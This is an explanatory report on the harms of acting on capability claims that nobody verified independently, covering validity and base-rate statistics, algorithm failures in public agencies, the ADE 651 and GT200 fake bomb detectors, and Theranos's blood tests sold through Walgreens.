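# Harms from deploying capability claims that were never verified

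## What it takes to verify a claim about what a system can do

Michigan's unemployment agency relied on a computer system that falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022, *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*). Police in Iraq searched cars for bombs with a hand-held detector that could not detect anything.

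Both institutions had acted on a capability claim, which is a statement that a system can do a stated task to a stated standard. Either the seller or the institution using the system may make the claim. Verifying it means checking it against evidence that whoever made it does not control. A seller can honestly call a system "95% accurate" and still leave the buyer unsure what it can do, because the phrase conflates four questions: whether the system runs as specified, whether it measures or predicts what the seller says it does, whether it does so on this buyer's people and records, and whether using it leaves people better off than what the buyer did before.

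### Four questions in one claim

Ordinary software purchasing tends to look little further than whether a program runs as specified, meaning that it carries out the computation its designers wrote down. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) reports interviews with employees of seven American cities, who described reviewing software for security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They did not usually check whether a product did its job, because buyers assume that a vendor has programmed its software correctly. That habit does little damage with a payroll program, but a predictive system can perform its calculation flawlessly when the calculation itself is the wrong one.

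Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies the concept to predictive software. Problems usually start with a proxy. Fraud, for example, requires intent, which no database records. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) recounts that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions therefore used inaccuracies in benefit claims as a proxy. Because honest mistakes are also inaccuracies, a system that learns from these records may score well against them and still flag confused claimants along with dishonest ones.

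Coston proposes a test for one version of this fault. The tester picks one outcome the finished algorithm ought to predict, such as how well a student does on a course, and one it ought not to predict, such as the student's race. Because the two outcomes may not be equally common, the tester rescales the algorithm's scores separately for each before comparing the average prediction errors. The algorithm passes only if its error on the legitimate outcome is lower by more than chance would explain. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed for gender but not for race. Failing the test is inconclusive, and passing it rules out only the one rival explanation that the tester thought to check.

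Even a valid system may work in one place and fail in another. External validation means testing a system on people, places or records other than those its maker built it on. The maker can run this test, but the result verifies a seller's claim only when someone else does the measuring. Developers more often do internal validation, which reuses the original data. *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research* ranks testing on new subjects as the most rigorous kind of validation. A review of 75 studies of AI for sepsis patients in intensive care, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, found external validation in 27 and prospective evidence in three. Several of the 27 built a model on one public database and tested it on another, so probably fewer than 27 had an outside tester. Hundreds of hospitals had already installed the sepsis alert made by the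 company Epic when outside researchers published a test of it and found that it performed poorly.

To be useful, a system must beat a baseline, which may be chance, current practice, or a simpler method. An alert that correctly identifies a patient whom a nurse is already treating adds no benefit, however good its statistics. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer doctors, calls for evidence of net benefit over existing strategies before a model goes into clinical use.

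### Why a good detector can be wrong eleven times in twelve

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people, and 100 of them are real cases of what it is looking for, a base rate of 1%. Its detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the real cases, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 | 100 |
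| Non-cases | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| All | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

The detector raises 1,080 alerts and 90 of them are right, which is about 8%. This share of correct alerts is the positive predictive value. In general it equals

sensitivity × base rate ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)],

and here that is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083. Eleven alerts in every twelve fall on the wrong person, simply because there are so many more wrong people available. Better sensitivity hardly helps. If the detector caught all 100 cases, its alerts would be right about 9% of the time. Specificity matters far more: at 99% nearly half the alerts would be right, and at 99.9% about nine in ten. *One or two serological assay testing strategy*, a modelling study of hepatitis tests, makes the same point, with false positives equalling true ones at a 1% base rate even when specificity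 is 99%.

People easily misread these figures. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that comes back positive for about 86% of men who have the disease. That 86% is the test's sensitivity. A positive result alone doesn't mean a man almost certainly has cancer, because his chances also depend on the base rate.

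Differences in base rate also let a seller mislead without lying. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* uses the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but if 5% have it, only 19% are. A company that ran its trial in a specialist clinic could truthfully quote the higher number to a buyer who will screen the general public. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between populations. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for most purposes, though it notes that the make-up of the population can shift them indirectly. A buyer who knows both figures and the local base rate can calculate what share of positive results will be correct, but still needs a local test to check that the two figures hold there.

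Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a worse guide than any of these. The detector in the table gets 9,000 of 10,000 verdicts right, so it is 90% accurate. A detector that never flagged anyone would get 9,900 right, and its seller could call it 99% accurate even though it would never find a case.

Makers of systems that produce a score rather than a yes or no often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that the system ranks a random real case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By the convention in *External validation of two prediction models identifying employees at risk*, 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, 0.8 to 0.9 is good, and anything higher is excellent. The detector in the table has an AUC of exactly 0.90 (counting ties as half), on the border between good and excellent. The AUC does not depend on the base rate or show where the user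 should set the alert threshold, so a police force or hospital cannot work out from it how many false alarms to expect.

Someone has to know the right answers to calculate any of these numbers, and that person can spoil the test. An operator who knows which car holds the explosive may steer a hand-held device towards it without meaning to. In a blind test, neither the operator nor the person running the test knows the right answers until it is over.

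### The assumption that systems work

Raji and colleagues argue that public debate about algorithms mostly skips the question of whether the systems work. They were not surprised that companies present their products as working, but were more struck that critics, scholars and legislators do the same. They call this the functionality assumption. AI ethics guidelines focus on bad actors misusing products that work, or on how to win the public's trust in them. Auditors of hiring software check that it selects protected groups at no less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often, but rarely ask whether its scores predict job performance. Much fairness research treats accuracy as something to trade against equal treatment, which assumes that the systems are accurate to begin with. Raji and colleagues argue that society can weigh a product's harms against its benefits only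 if the product works, because otherwise it has no benefits to weigh.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" shows how often the assumption that AI systems work is wrong. It starts from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies compiled by journalists, narrows it to 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorts the failures into four classes.

Impossible tasks are those that no system could do, usually because the data have no plausible connection with the target. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a person's face. Engineering failures come from mistakes in design or construction. Idaho limited Medicaid assistance for people with developmental disabilities using a formula whose developers had discarded two-thirds of their records as erroneous or senseless and used the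 rest. Failures after deployment appear when a system meets conditions or habits its designers did not plan for. The Las Vegas police, for example, used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.

Communication failures come from what the seller tells the buyer. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-matching product at its default setting, the product falsely matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95% or 99%, but its own marketing had used 80% or 85%. At least one police client said it had not known that it needed to change the default.

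The classes of failure call for different checks. Local testing could not have made the face-to-criminality software work. The Las Vegas system might have done well on good photographs, and only a trial with the pictures that officers actually used would have exposed the problem. The collection of 283 incidents can show how varied the failures are but not what share of products fail, because people seldom report software that works.

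Later work mostly supports the argument. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), on regulating systems that attempt impossible tasks, urges lawmakers to make whether a system works their central question. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces the taxonomy but seriously qualifies Raji and colleagues' view that claims about function are often easier to measure than other harms. It finds that representative tests are technically difficult to design for general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot with thousands of uses, and some faults may appear only in real use. The original point therefore holds best for systems with one job and a checkable answer, such as one that flags fraud. The 2022 paper also called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", which has become much less plausible as systems have grown more capable, but the main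 argument does not depend on that remark.

Their optimism about the law needs more correction. They observed that existing law already covers products that do not work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving intent, and buyers have implied warranties that goods are fit for their purpose. But *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools and found that a substantial majority disclaim warranties, void promises made outside the contract and cap damages. A salesperson's assurance about accuracy may then be unenforceable. Large agencies can negotiate better terms than these standard online ones, but *Legacy Procurement Practices* found that cities buying cheap tools generally accept the vendor's terms unchanged.

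### Why buyers accept claims untested

Some buyers do check the models they use. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among surveyed American hospitals using predictive models, 62.6% said they evaluated accuracy for all or most of their models in 2023, and 70.7% in 2024. For bias, the figures were 45% and 56.9%. All of this is self-reported, and the surveys don't show how thorough the evaluations were. In 2024, about three in ten of these hospitals did not report evaluating most of their models for accuracy.

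One reason capability claims go unverified is that the seller holds the evidence. Many American governments now ask vendors to fill in an "AI FactSheet", a form with 23 open questions from the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. The completed form is a vendor self-report, which the buyer does not check. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed forms. Twenty-one gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. None of the reported evaluations used public test data. One vendor offered "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer can neither reproduce nor compare with a rival's figure. Companies that volunteer for a transparency scheme are presumably among the more forthcoming, so other vendors may disclose even less.

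In interviews, vendors explained why they were reluctant to share information. Some saw the form as advertising, since the coalition publishes many of the answers in a searchable registry. Others feared that competitors would get technical details through public records requests. Vendors who build on another company's model often cannot answer because they do not know what went into it. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are useful for opening a conversation but unsuitable as a basis for certifying quality.

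Buyers need enough expertise to interpret vendors' answers. A privacy specialist in *Legacy Procurement Practices* described asking vendors for a statistical measure of fit and not knowing whether the reply was good. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give false information. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service, which ran English exams for visa applicants in Britain, used voice recognition to look for candidates who had someone else take the test for them. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable. Raji and colleagues quote the National Audit Office's finding that the Home Office lacked the expertise to validate these results and did not seek an expert opinion on them at that stage. The Home Office began cancelling visas anyway. Experts later disputed the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%.

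Contracts also make verification harder. Cities had to sign before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, so they could test it only after committing. Some software licences contain a "DeWitt clause", which stops users and competitors from publishing benchmark results, as *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) explains. Becker's Hospital Review's *Investigation reveals ‘gag clauses’ built into Epic, Cerner, Allscripts EHR contracts* reports that Politico obtained 11 contracts for hospital electronic record systems and found clauses in 10 that vendors could use to prevent disclosure of problems. Vendors may no longer stop users from discussing matters such as usability, according to the American Medical Association's *Can physicians openly discuss EHR issues?*

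Such terms most affect independent auditors, who neither sell the system they examine nor answer to those who sell or run it. Researchers who look for security holes in conventional software have legal safeguards and promises from companies not to take legal action against them. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* reports that people who test AI models for safety have no comparable protection, and more than 350 researchers and advocates have signed a letter asking for it.

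AI tools can also escape review because they are cheap or adopted in haste. Many cities let employees buy anything under a set price on a government card, on the theory that cheap purchases carry little risk. Many AI tools are cheap or free, so they can enter an office without anyone reviewing them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments relaxed rules on data sharing to speed up the development of diagnostic tools. For some time nobody tested whether these tools were useful, and Raji and colleagues report that researchers later found them wholly unsuitable for clinical use. Adoption can also be fast without an emergency. The share of American hospitals using generative AI rose from about 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) warn in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that this pace probably makes effective governance harder.

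A test also needs someone with the authority to act on the results. One city's IT director, whose rules made an AI review compulsory, refused a purchase when the vendor called basic performance figures proprietary. In other cities the reviewers had no such power, and purchases that failed to meet city standards went ahead. New York's transit authority continued its facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

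## The ADE 651 and GT200 bomb detectors

Iraqi police at checkpoints carried a detector called the ADE 651, a plastic grip with a hinged metal antenna and no battery. Its British seller, ATSC, run by a former salesman, Jim McCormick, told customers that it ran on the operator's static electricity and that a slot-in card tuned it to a chosen substance. As the operator walked past a car, the antenna would supposedly swing to point at any explosives inside. ATSC's sales material claimed that the device could detect substances up to a kilometre away, through walls, under water, and from aircraft five kilometres up.

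Another British firm, Global Technical, sold a very similar device called the GT200. Its owner, Gary Bolton, claimed it had a range of 700 metres on the ground and 4 km in the air, even through lead-lined walls, according to the BBC's *Gary Bolton guilty of selling fake bomb detectors*. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) reports that the maker also claimed it could detect picograms (trillionths of a gram) of a substance.

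Neither device had any working parts. Cambridge computer scientists examined an ADE 651 card meant to detect TNT and found a shop anti-theft tag. One of them suspected, in a 2010 post on their blog Light Blue Touchpaper, that the seller chose such tags because they were cheap, flat and looked vaguely electronic. X-rays of the GT200 showed an empty box.

Bolton charged up to £10,000 for a GT200, but the final buyers often paid far more. Thailand bought over 700 at an average of about $30,000 each, or $21 million in total, the Associated Press reported. Mexico's government bought more than 940, most of them for the army. Iraq was probably the biggest customer for the ADE 651, but estimates of its purchases differ. Corruption Tracker's *The Worldwide Fake Bomb Detector Scam* gives £53 million for at least 5,000 devices, while *The bomb detector that bombed*, in Maclean's, gives $85 million for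 2,000 in 2008 and 2009 alone. An associate of ATSC put the cost of making an ADE 651 at £150.

### Bombs that got through and people who did not

At hundreds of Iraqi checkpoints, officers often used the ADE 651 wand instead of searching vehicles by hand. In 2009, a guard and a driver for The New York Times, both licensed to carry guns, drove two AK-47 rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints that used the device, and nobody found them. The device also repeatedly flagged drivers who wore perfume.

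The ADE 651 could not detect anything, so checkpoints that relied on it could catch a bomb only if an officer noticed something else. The number of people who died as a result can only be inferred, because an exact count would require knowing which routes the bombers took and whether a hand search would have caught them. At McCormick's trial, a British brigadier, Simon Marriner, called it inescapable that bombs had gone off after passing through checkpoints and that Iraqi civilians had died. The judge said that the sales had "in all probability" contributed to deaths and injuries. The Intercept's *This Fake Bomb Detector Is Blamed for Hundreds of Deaths* (2015) gives a rough toll in its title.

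In Thailand, where the army was fighting separatists in the mostly Muslim far south, journalists could link specific bombings to specific GT200 scans. Isra News Agency's *Army places full confidence in GT 200* reports that a car bomb exploded in the town of Sungai Kolok on 6 October 2009 after a GT200 had failed to detect it, and that a motorcycle bomb exploded in a market in Yala on 19 October after another failure. The first bomb killed one person and injured dozens, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*. Security forces disputed the Yala failure, saying the bombers had ridden their motorcycle away and brought it back after the scan, according to Isra News Agency's *Is GT200 a bogus bomb detector like ADE-651?*. If that is right, a perfect detector would also have missed the Yala bomb, but the Sungai Kolok failure has no such explanation.

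False alarms from the GT200 also harmed people in Thailand. During security sweeps, soldiers lined up Malay Muslim men and pointed the device at them to look for traces of explosive on their bodies. Justice Ministry officials said that a reading could not serve as evidence in court, but the army treated it as grounds for detention under an emergency decree, which allowed 30 days in informal custody without effective judicial oversight. Human Rights Watch's *Thailand* (2010) reports an estimate from civil rights lawyers that about 10% of suspected insurgents arrested since 2007 were arrested because of a GT200 reading.

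Human Rights Watch also said that soldiers had tortured many of the people the device implicated. Its worst example is Yapa Kaseng, an imam whom soldiers arrested in March 2008 and tortured to death two days later. The unit that arrested him regularly used the GT200 in his district, but Human Rights Watch does not state that a reading led to his arrest.

In Mexico the army used the GT200 to justify searching houses and detaining people. The national human rights commission recommended against using it, noting that illegal searches had risen dramatically since its adoption. The commission added that even a working device would violate the right to privacy. At least one man accused of drug trafficking went free after Mochán's written critique of the device came before the court.

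### The tests, from 1995 to 2011

The first known device in this family was the Quadro Tracker, which an American company sold to police and schools in the 1990s. Its inventor had wanted to find lost golf balls. Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory, examined it in October 1995, and the FBI obtained a ban on its sale the next year. A jury acquitted three of the company's executives in 1997. On 20 March 1998, Sandia ran a blind test of the DKL LifeGuard, a similar-looking device for finding hidden people. Murray's *Double-blind evaluation of the DKL LifeGuard Model 2* reports that a senior manager from the company that made it operated the device and did no better than chance.

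Britain also had warnings. In 1999 Bolton asked an army team that promoted British equipment abroad to assess the Mole, the device that Global Technical sold before the GT200. The engineers found it unreliable, with an accuracy of about 30%. That figure is hard to interpret without the number of hiding places, since guessing among four would be right 25% of the time. The government confirmed in *Test methodology and results for 'Mole'* (2013) that a government scientist, Tim Sheldon, tested the Mole again in September 2001 and that officials circulated a note of his method and results. The International Business Times reported from Bolton's trial that tests in 2001 had found a detection rate of 9% and that Bolton knew of them.

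Sandia Lab News (2002) describes Sandia's test of the Mole in Denver in 2002. Staff put 20 grams of C4 explosive in a film canister and placed four cardboard boxes at the corners of a hallway that ran round the building. A sales representative who claimed over 95% accuracy with the Mole did the searching. In five warm-up trials, he watched the testers hide the explosive and then found it every time. He agreed that the conditions were fair. For each of 20 further trials, the testers tossed two coins out of his sight to choose a box, and the people who hid the explosive stayed away from the search.

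This time he picked the right box six times in 20. Puzzled, he suggested that explosive powder had contaminated all the boxes, so Sandia checked them with a laboratory instrument and found no trace. The National Institute of Justice's *Double-Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* gives the same count, though it misprints the share as 33.3% instead of 30%.

After that the Mole left the market. McCormick, who had been one of its distributors, copied Quadro's golf-ball finder, put an ATSC label on it and sold it as a bomb detector. The ADE 651 was a later version. Bolton's company brought out the GT200, which Thailand first bought in 2004. The British army's export team had supplied letters recommending the GT200 without ever testing the device. According to Corruption Tracker, Bolton doctored letters of recommendation.

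The Thai government ordered a test in early 2010, after the two October bombings and the British government's warning. Testers hid 20 grams of C4 in one of four identical boxes without telling the operators which. Business Recorder's *Dogs detect bombs better than British detectors* (2010) quotes the prime minister, Abhisit Vejjajiva, as saying that the GT200 found it in four of 20 runs. Human Rights Watch reports the same result as 20%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

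In a test in October 2010, Michael Sutherland, a Cambridge physicist, got two correct results in 24 searches for TNT. Bolton was invited but did not attend. A year later a Mexican judge ordered the army to take part in another test as evidence in a drugs case. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís ran it in a disused ballroom, where army-certified operators had to find which of eight boxes held more than 1,600 stimulant pills and four bullets.

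| Test | Boxes | Correct when the operator knew the box | Correct when the operator did not know | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia, Mole, 2002 | 4 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 20 | 5 |
| Thailand, GT200, 2010 | 4 | – | 4 of 20 | 5 |
| Mexico, GT200, 2011 | 8 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | 2.5 |

### What twenty trials can settle

If a device is a dummy and there are four boxes, each trial is a guess with a one in four chance of success. The probability of exactly k correct answers in 20 trials is

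C(20, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways of choosing which k of the 20 trials come out right. The average is 5. Adding up the probabilities for 10 and above gives 0.014, so if a buyer sets the pass mark at 10, a dummy will pass by luck only about 1.4% of the time. A device that finds the explosive 80% of the time will miss that mark in about one test out of 1,800. The two are very hard to confuse, and the equipment comes to some boxes, a coin and a sample of explosive. The Mexican searches, with breaks, ran from 12:45 until about seven in the evening.

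By the same calculation, a device that does nothing would score four or fewer about 41% of the time, so the Thai score is an ordinary result for such a device, although Human Rights Watch described it as worse than a roll of the dice. The combined score in the Thai and Sandia trials is 10 out of 40, exactly what would be expected from guessing.

Twenty trials cannot rule out a device that is slightly better than chance. A device that was right half the time would score below 10 in roughly 40% of such tests. But it would score four or lower only about 0.6% of the time, and the sellers claimed accuracy far above half. The test is also easier than real use, because the operator knows that one of the boxes holds explosive. At a checkpoint, almost every car carries no explosive, so a useful detector must also avoid false alarms.

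The United Nations force in Lebanon needed only two days to test the ADE 651. It had bought five of the devices for £46,000, and ATSC offered it 80 more. When the company declined to supply evidence and suggested that the UN run its own tests, the force did so and found the device not fit for purpose.

### Why operators believed in it

The antenna on these devices swings freely, so a slight tilt of the hand can move it. People make such movements without noticing, especially when they expect something to happen, which psychologists call the ideomotor effect. Dowsers rely on it when they look for water with a forked stick. An operator who thinks a driver looks nervous may therefore see the antenna turn towards the car and sincerely take this as a detection. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís judged their operators to be fully confident before the test and concluded that users steer the device towards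 where they expect the target to be, perhaps without realizing it.

Demonstrations strengthened belief in the detectors because the demonstrator usually knew the answer. The same people using the same devices got perfect scores when they knew the answer, shown in the table's third column, and poor scores when they did not, shown beside them. A general who saw only the first kind of trial would have had good reason to be impressed.

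The theory behind the devices also let operators and officials excuse every failure. During the Mexican test, one operator worried that the neighbours might be taking medicine, complained that an envelope smelled of marijuana, and said that climbing stairs had made him too agitated to search well. The other said the device was probably picking out boxes next to the right one, although the manual gave an error of two metres and the boxes were about six metres apart. A Thai deputy interior minister said the device failed at Sungai Kolok because the officer was too nervous, which had raised his temperature.

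Field experience could not correct the belief that the detectors worked. Most cars carry no bomb, so a wand that stays still is nearly always right, and nobody could count the bombs it missed unless they exploded. When the wand pointed at someone, soldiers searched that person and sometimes found a weapon, because they tended to scan people they already suspected. They remembered these finds as successes for the device.

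### Use after exposure

Britain banned the export of such devices to Iraq and Afghanistan from 27 January 2010, after an investigation by the BBC programme Newsnight. Hawley and Jones reported in *UK warns world about useless 'bomb detectors'* that the ban did not cover other countries, where the Foreign Office relied on warnings. By then British officials had known about the Mole for more than eight years.

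Abhisit stopped new purchases in Thailand after the February test but did not forbid the army to use the GT200s it had. The army kept deploying them in the south, even though some soldiers worried that relying on the readings put them in danger, according to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out*. Porntip Rojanasunan, who headed the Justice Ministry's forensic institute, had called the device "better than nothing" and said that operators should check its readings with other equipment. Officials also defended it as a boost to morale, according to a statement by the Working Group on Justice for Peace, a Thai rights group, published by Prachatai. But a soldier who trusts a useless detector may skip a search he would otherwise have made and walk up to a bomb, or he may arrest the wrong man.

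Bribery also played a part in Iraq. General Jihad al-Jabiri, who ran the Interior Ministry's counter-explosives unit, publicly defended the ADE 651 and said he knew more about bombs than the Americans did. He later went to prison for taking millions of dollars in bribes from McCormick. The ministry's inspector-general said he had advised against the purchase in 2008.

A London jury convicted McCormick of fraud in April 2013, and he was sentenced to ten years in prison. Another jury convicted Bolton that July, and he was sentenced to seven. Prosecutors had to show that the men knew their products did not work, which is not always possible to prove against resellers. The Nation's *Court dismisses fraud case over bogus GT200 bomb detectors* reports that a Thai court cleared a supplier that had sold the armed forces eight GT200s for 10.4 million baht, because there was no good evidence that its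 executives knew the devices were faulty.

Fake bomb detectors remained in use after the convictions. In November 2015 The Intercept reported that sensitive sites around the world still used the ADE 651, reportedly including hotels in Egyptian resorts. Iraqi police were still carrying fake detectors on 3 July 2016, when a truck bomb killed more than 300 people in the Karrada district of Baghdad. It has not been established whether the truck passed one of them. Soon afterwards Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi ordered the police to stop using the devices, more than six years after Britain banned their export to Iraq.

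## Theranos blood tests in Walgreens stores

Theranos, a California company founded by Elizabeth Holmes, sold blood tests that gave plausible numbers, many of them close to right, so a patient or doctor could not spot a bad result by looking at it. In January 2010 the company emailed Walgreens, the largest American drugstore chain, claiming that its small devices could run any blood test on a few drops from a finger, in real time and for less than half the price of an ordinary laboratory. It also gave Walgreens a list of 192 tests that it said the devices could run.

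Theranos's machine, the Edison, could not have run half of the 192 tests on the list, however well it worked, according to an extract from John Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* on the site of its publisher, Knopf Doubleday. The Edison used only immunoassays, in which antibodies bind to the substance being measured, and those tests need other methods.

### How Theranos ran the tests

Walgreens began selling the tests in September 2013 in one Palo Alto store, and over the next year added 40 stores around Phoenix. Staff pricked a customer's finger, filled a tiny tube called a nanotainer and sent it to a Theranos laboratory. The laboratory ran a few tests on the Edison. It ran most of the others on commercial analysers that Theranos had modified, and diluted the samples because those machines needed more blood than a finger-prick yields. For about 40% of the tests sold, staff instead drew blood from a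 vein.

Diluting a sample magnifies measurement errors. Suppose an analyser can be off by 2 units at any concentration. If an undiluted sample contains 50 units, that is a 4% error. If a technician dilutes the sample fivefold, the concentration falls to 10 units, but the reading may still be off by 2. Multiplying the reading by five to correct for the dilution also multiplies the error, to 10 units, or 20%. Any mistake in measuring the diluting liquid adds to the error, and a substance that was already scarce may fall below the level the machine can measure reliably.

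Finger-prick blood is also harder to measure than blood from a vein. A lancet cuts through tissue, so the drop contains some tissue fluid, and squeezing the finger can burst red cells and spill their contents into the sample. BioSpace's *Theranos Hit Again as New Study Shows Firm's Tests Aren't as Reliable* mentions a Rice University study that cast doubt on tests using a single drop. Walgreens employees reported that the nanotainers broke, leaked, trapped air bubbles and sometimes failed to draw up the blood.

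### What Walgreens accepted in place of a test

Most public information about Walgreens' deal with Theranos comes from court filings in a later lawsuit by customers, in which the two sides give different accounts. In April 2010 Holmes sent Walgreens three "independent due diligence reports" bearing the names of the drug companies GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer and Schering-Plough. A Walgreens vice president who had worked for a large laboratory company read them and judged the technology state of the art. Holmes admitted at her trial that Theranos had written the reports and that she had added the logos, according to Walgreens' *Motion for Summary Judgment as to All Class Claims* (2023). Consultants had urged Walgreens to speak to the companies that had supposedly validated the technology, which might have exposed the forgery.

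The same month, Walgreens brought in a team from the Johns Hopkins School of Medicine that included two laboratory directors. After a four-hour meeting, the team produced a two-page report that called the technology "novel and sound", listed accuracy among its strengths and found no major weaknesses. The team had looked at data that Theranos supplied. It did not analyse the technology itself, and it could not have examined the equipment that Theranos later used on customers, which did not yet exist in that form. The report carried a disclaimer that it was not an endorsement. Walgreens maintains that Theranos demonstrated its device to the team, while a lawyer for the customers told the court that the Hopkins staff never saw the technology in person, Courthouse News reported. Either way, the evidence came from Theranos, and the review associated it with a famous hospital. One of the directors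 had been talking to Theranos for two years about using its technology at Hopkins.

Walgreens hired a consultant, Kevin Hunter, who tried to check Theranos's results. Hunter ran a small firm and had spent eight years at Quest Diagnostics, one of the two largest American laboratory companies. Walgreens signed a preliminary contract with Theranos on 30 July 2010, and on 24 August Hunter visited Theranos with a Walgreens delegation. He asked to see the laboratory, but Holmes refused. Two weeks before the visit, he had also asked Theranos to run a vitamin D test on him and on Jay Rosan, the Walgreens executive who championed the deal. A Stanford Hospital pathologist was standing by to have their blood drawn again that evening so that Hunter could compare the results. Holmes said she had been given too little notice.

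Hunter then recommended that a reputable laboratory run parallel tests, that Walgreens place a project director at Theranos, and that someone open the device to see how it worked. Sobol, Heller and colleagues (2023), the customers' lawyers, wrote in *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Walgreens’ Motion for Summary Judgment* that Walgreens did none of this. They say Walgreens forbade Hunter to open the device and asked him to stay away from meetings with Theranos so that it could "get this thing done". They say it did so because it feared a rival such as CVS would sign with Theranos first.

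Walgreens replied that Hunter had been enthusiastic. His June 2010 report said that Theranos could be a "game changer for the lab industry", and after the August visit he reported that he felt good about the company. Several Walgreens employees testified that he never told them the technology did not work. That may well be true, but he had little basis for telling them so because nobody had let him measure anything.

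In June 2012 Walgreens agreed to pay Theranos a $100 million "innovation fee" and to buy a $40 million convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. By then Walgreens was relying heavily on Theranos's federal certificate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), the law that sets standards for American laboratories. To keep the certificate, a laboratory must take part in proficiency testing, in which an outside programme sends it samples and checks its results. That month Theranos gave two Walgreens executives its proficiency testing reports, which named the equipment used. Sobol and colleagues say this was conventional machinery approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The good scores therefore came from different machines from the ones Walgreens thought it was buying access to. One of the two executives, a former Quest manager, reviewed the reports and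 was satisfied.

That October, Walgreens hired another former Quest executive, Paul Rust, for a one-day review. Rosan asked him only to report on data that Theranos provided. Rust later testified that this made him uneasy, because laboratories often break the rules of proficiency testing and a proper review would include talking to the scientists. He reported "excellent performance", although the summary he saw did not identify the equipment.

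Theranos also tested the blood of Walgreens executives in July and August 2013, and the results looked accurate. Trial evidence later showed that the company had used a "demo app" that hid failures, and had corrected or removed results it thought questionable before sending them. The seller controlled the demonstration, as with the bomb detectors. By then the company's board included former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, former defence secretary William Perry and retired Marine general James Mattis, none of whom was there to check the blood tests.

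Nurse practitioners in the stores asked for proof that the finger-prick tests were accurate, and Walgreens gave them Theranos's own comparison studies. In mid-2014 Walgreens's chief medical officer reviewed four patients' results and found possible false positives. He recommended that Walgreens analyse a larger sample and have a traditional laboratory retest abnormal results using blood drawn from a vein. According to the customers' lawyers, Walgreens instead had Theranos show him more of its own data. Walgreens says he was satisfied with the data.

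### Sixty volunteers in five days

The test that Hunter wanted finally took place in July 2015, without Walgreens. In *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults*, Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues compared Theranos with Quest and LabCorp, the two largest laboratory companies. They recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix, who fasted and avoided exercise. Each gave blood four times within six and a half hours, first from a vein, then by finger-prick at two Theranos outlets, then from a vein again. The researchers divided the vein samples between Quest and LabCorp and ordered the same 22 measurements, mostly blood counts and cholesterol, from all three companies.

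| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible measurements | 2,640 | 7,920 | 7,920 |
| No result returned | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Outside the company's own normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |

The three companies tested blood drawn from the same people on the same day, so they should have flagged about the same share of results as abnormal. Across 22 measurements, the gap comes to roughly one extra abnormal result per person. Each extra result could lead to a repeat test, a doctor's visit or needless worry.

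At a total cholesterol of 200 milligrams per decilitre, around which doctors begin to call it high, Theranos's results were 9.3% lower than those of Quest and LabCorp, which differed from each other by 1.9%. Federal standards allow a total error of 10%, so this bias left little room for random error. A patient whose cholesterol was 215 would on average have got a reading of about 195 from Theranos and might have gone without treatment.

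The study also found significant differences between services on 15 of the 22 measurements, but this is weaker evidence against Theranos because it includes differences between the two established companies. Joel Dudley, one of the researchers, said that most of the variation was within clinically acceptable limits but that several wrong results would have led to wrong medical decisions, according to The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos*. Theranos wrote to the researchers to question their work. Frederick Kiechle, a pathologist not involved in the study, told Fortune (2016) that the study was about as well organized as the company's secrecy allowed.

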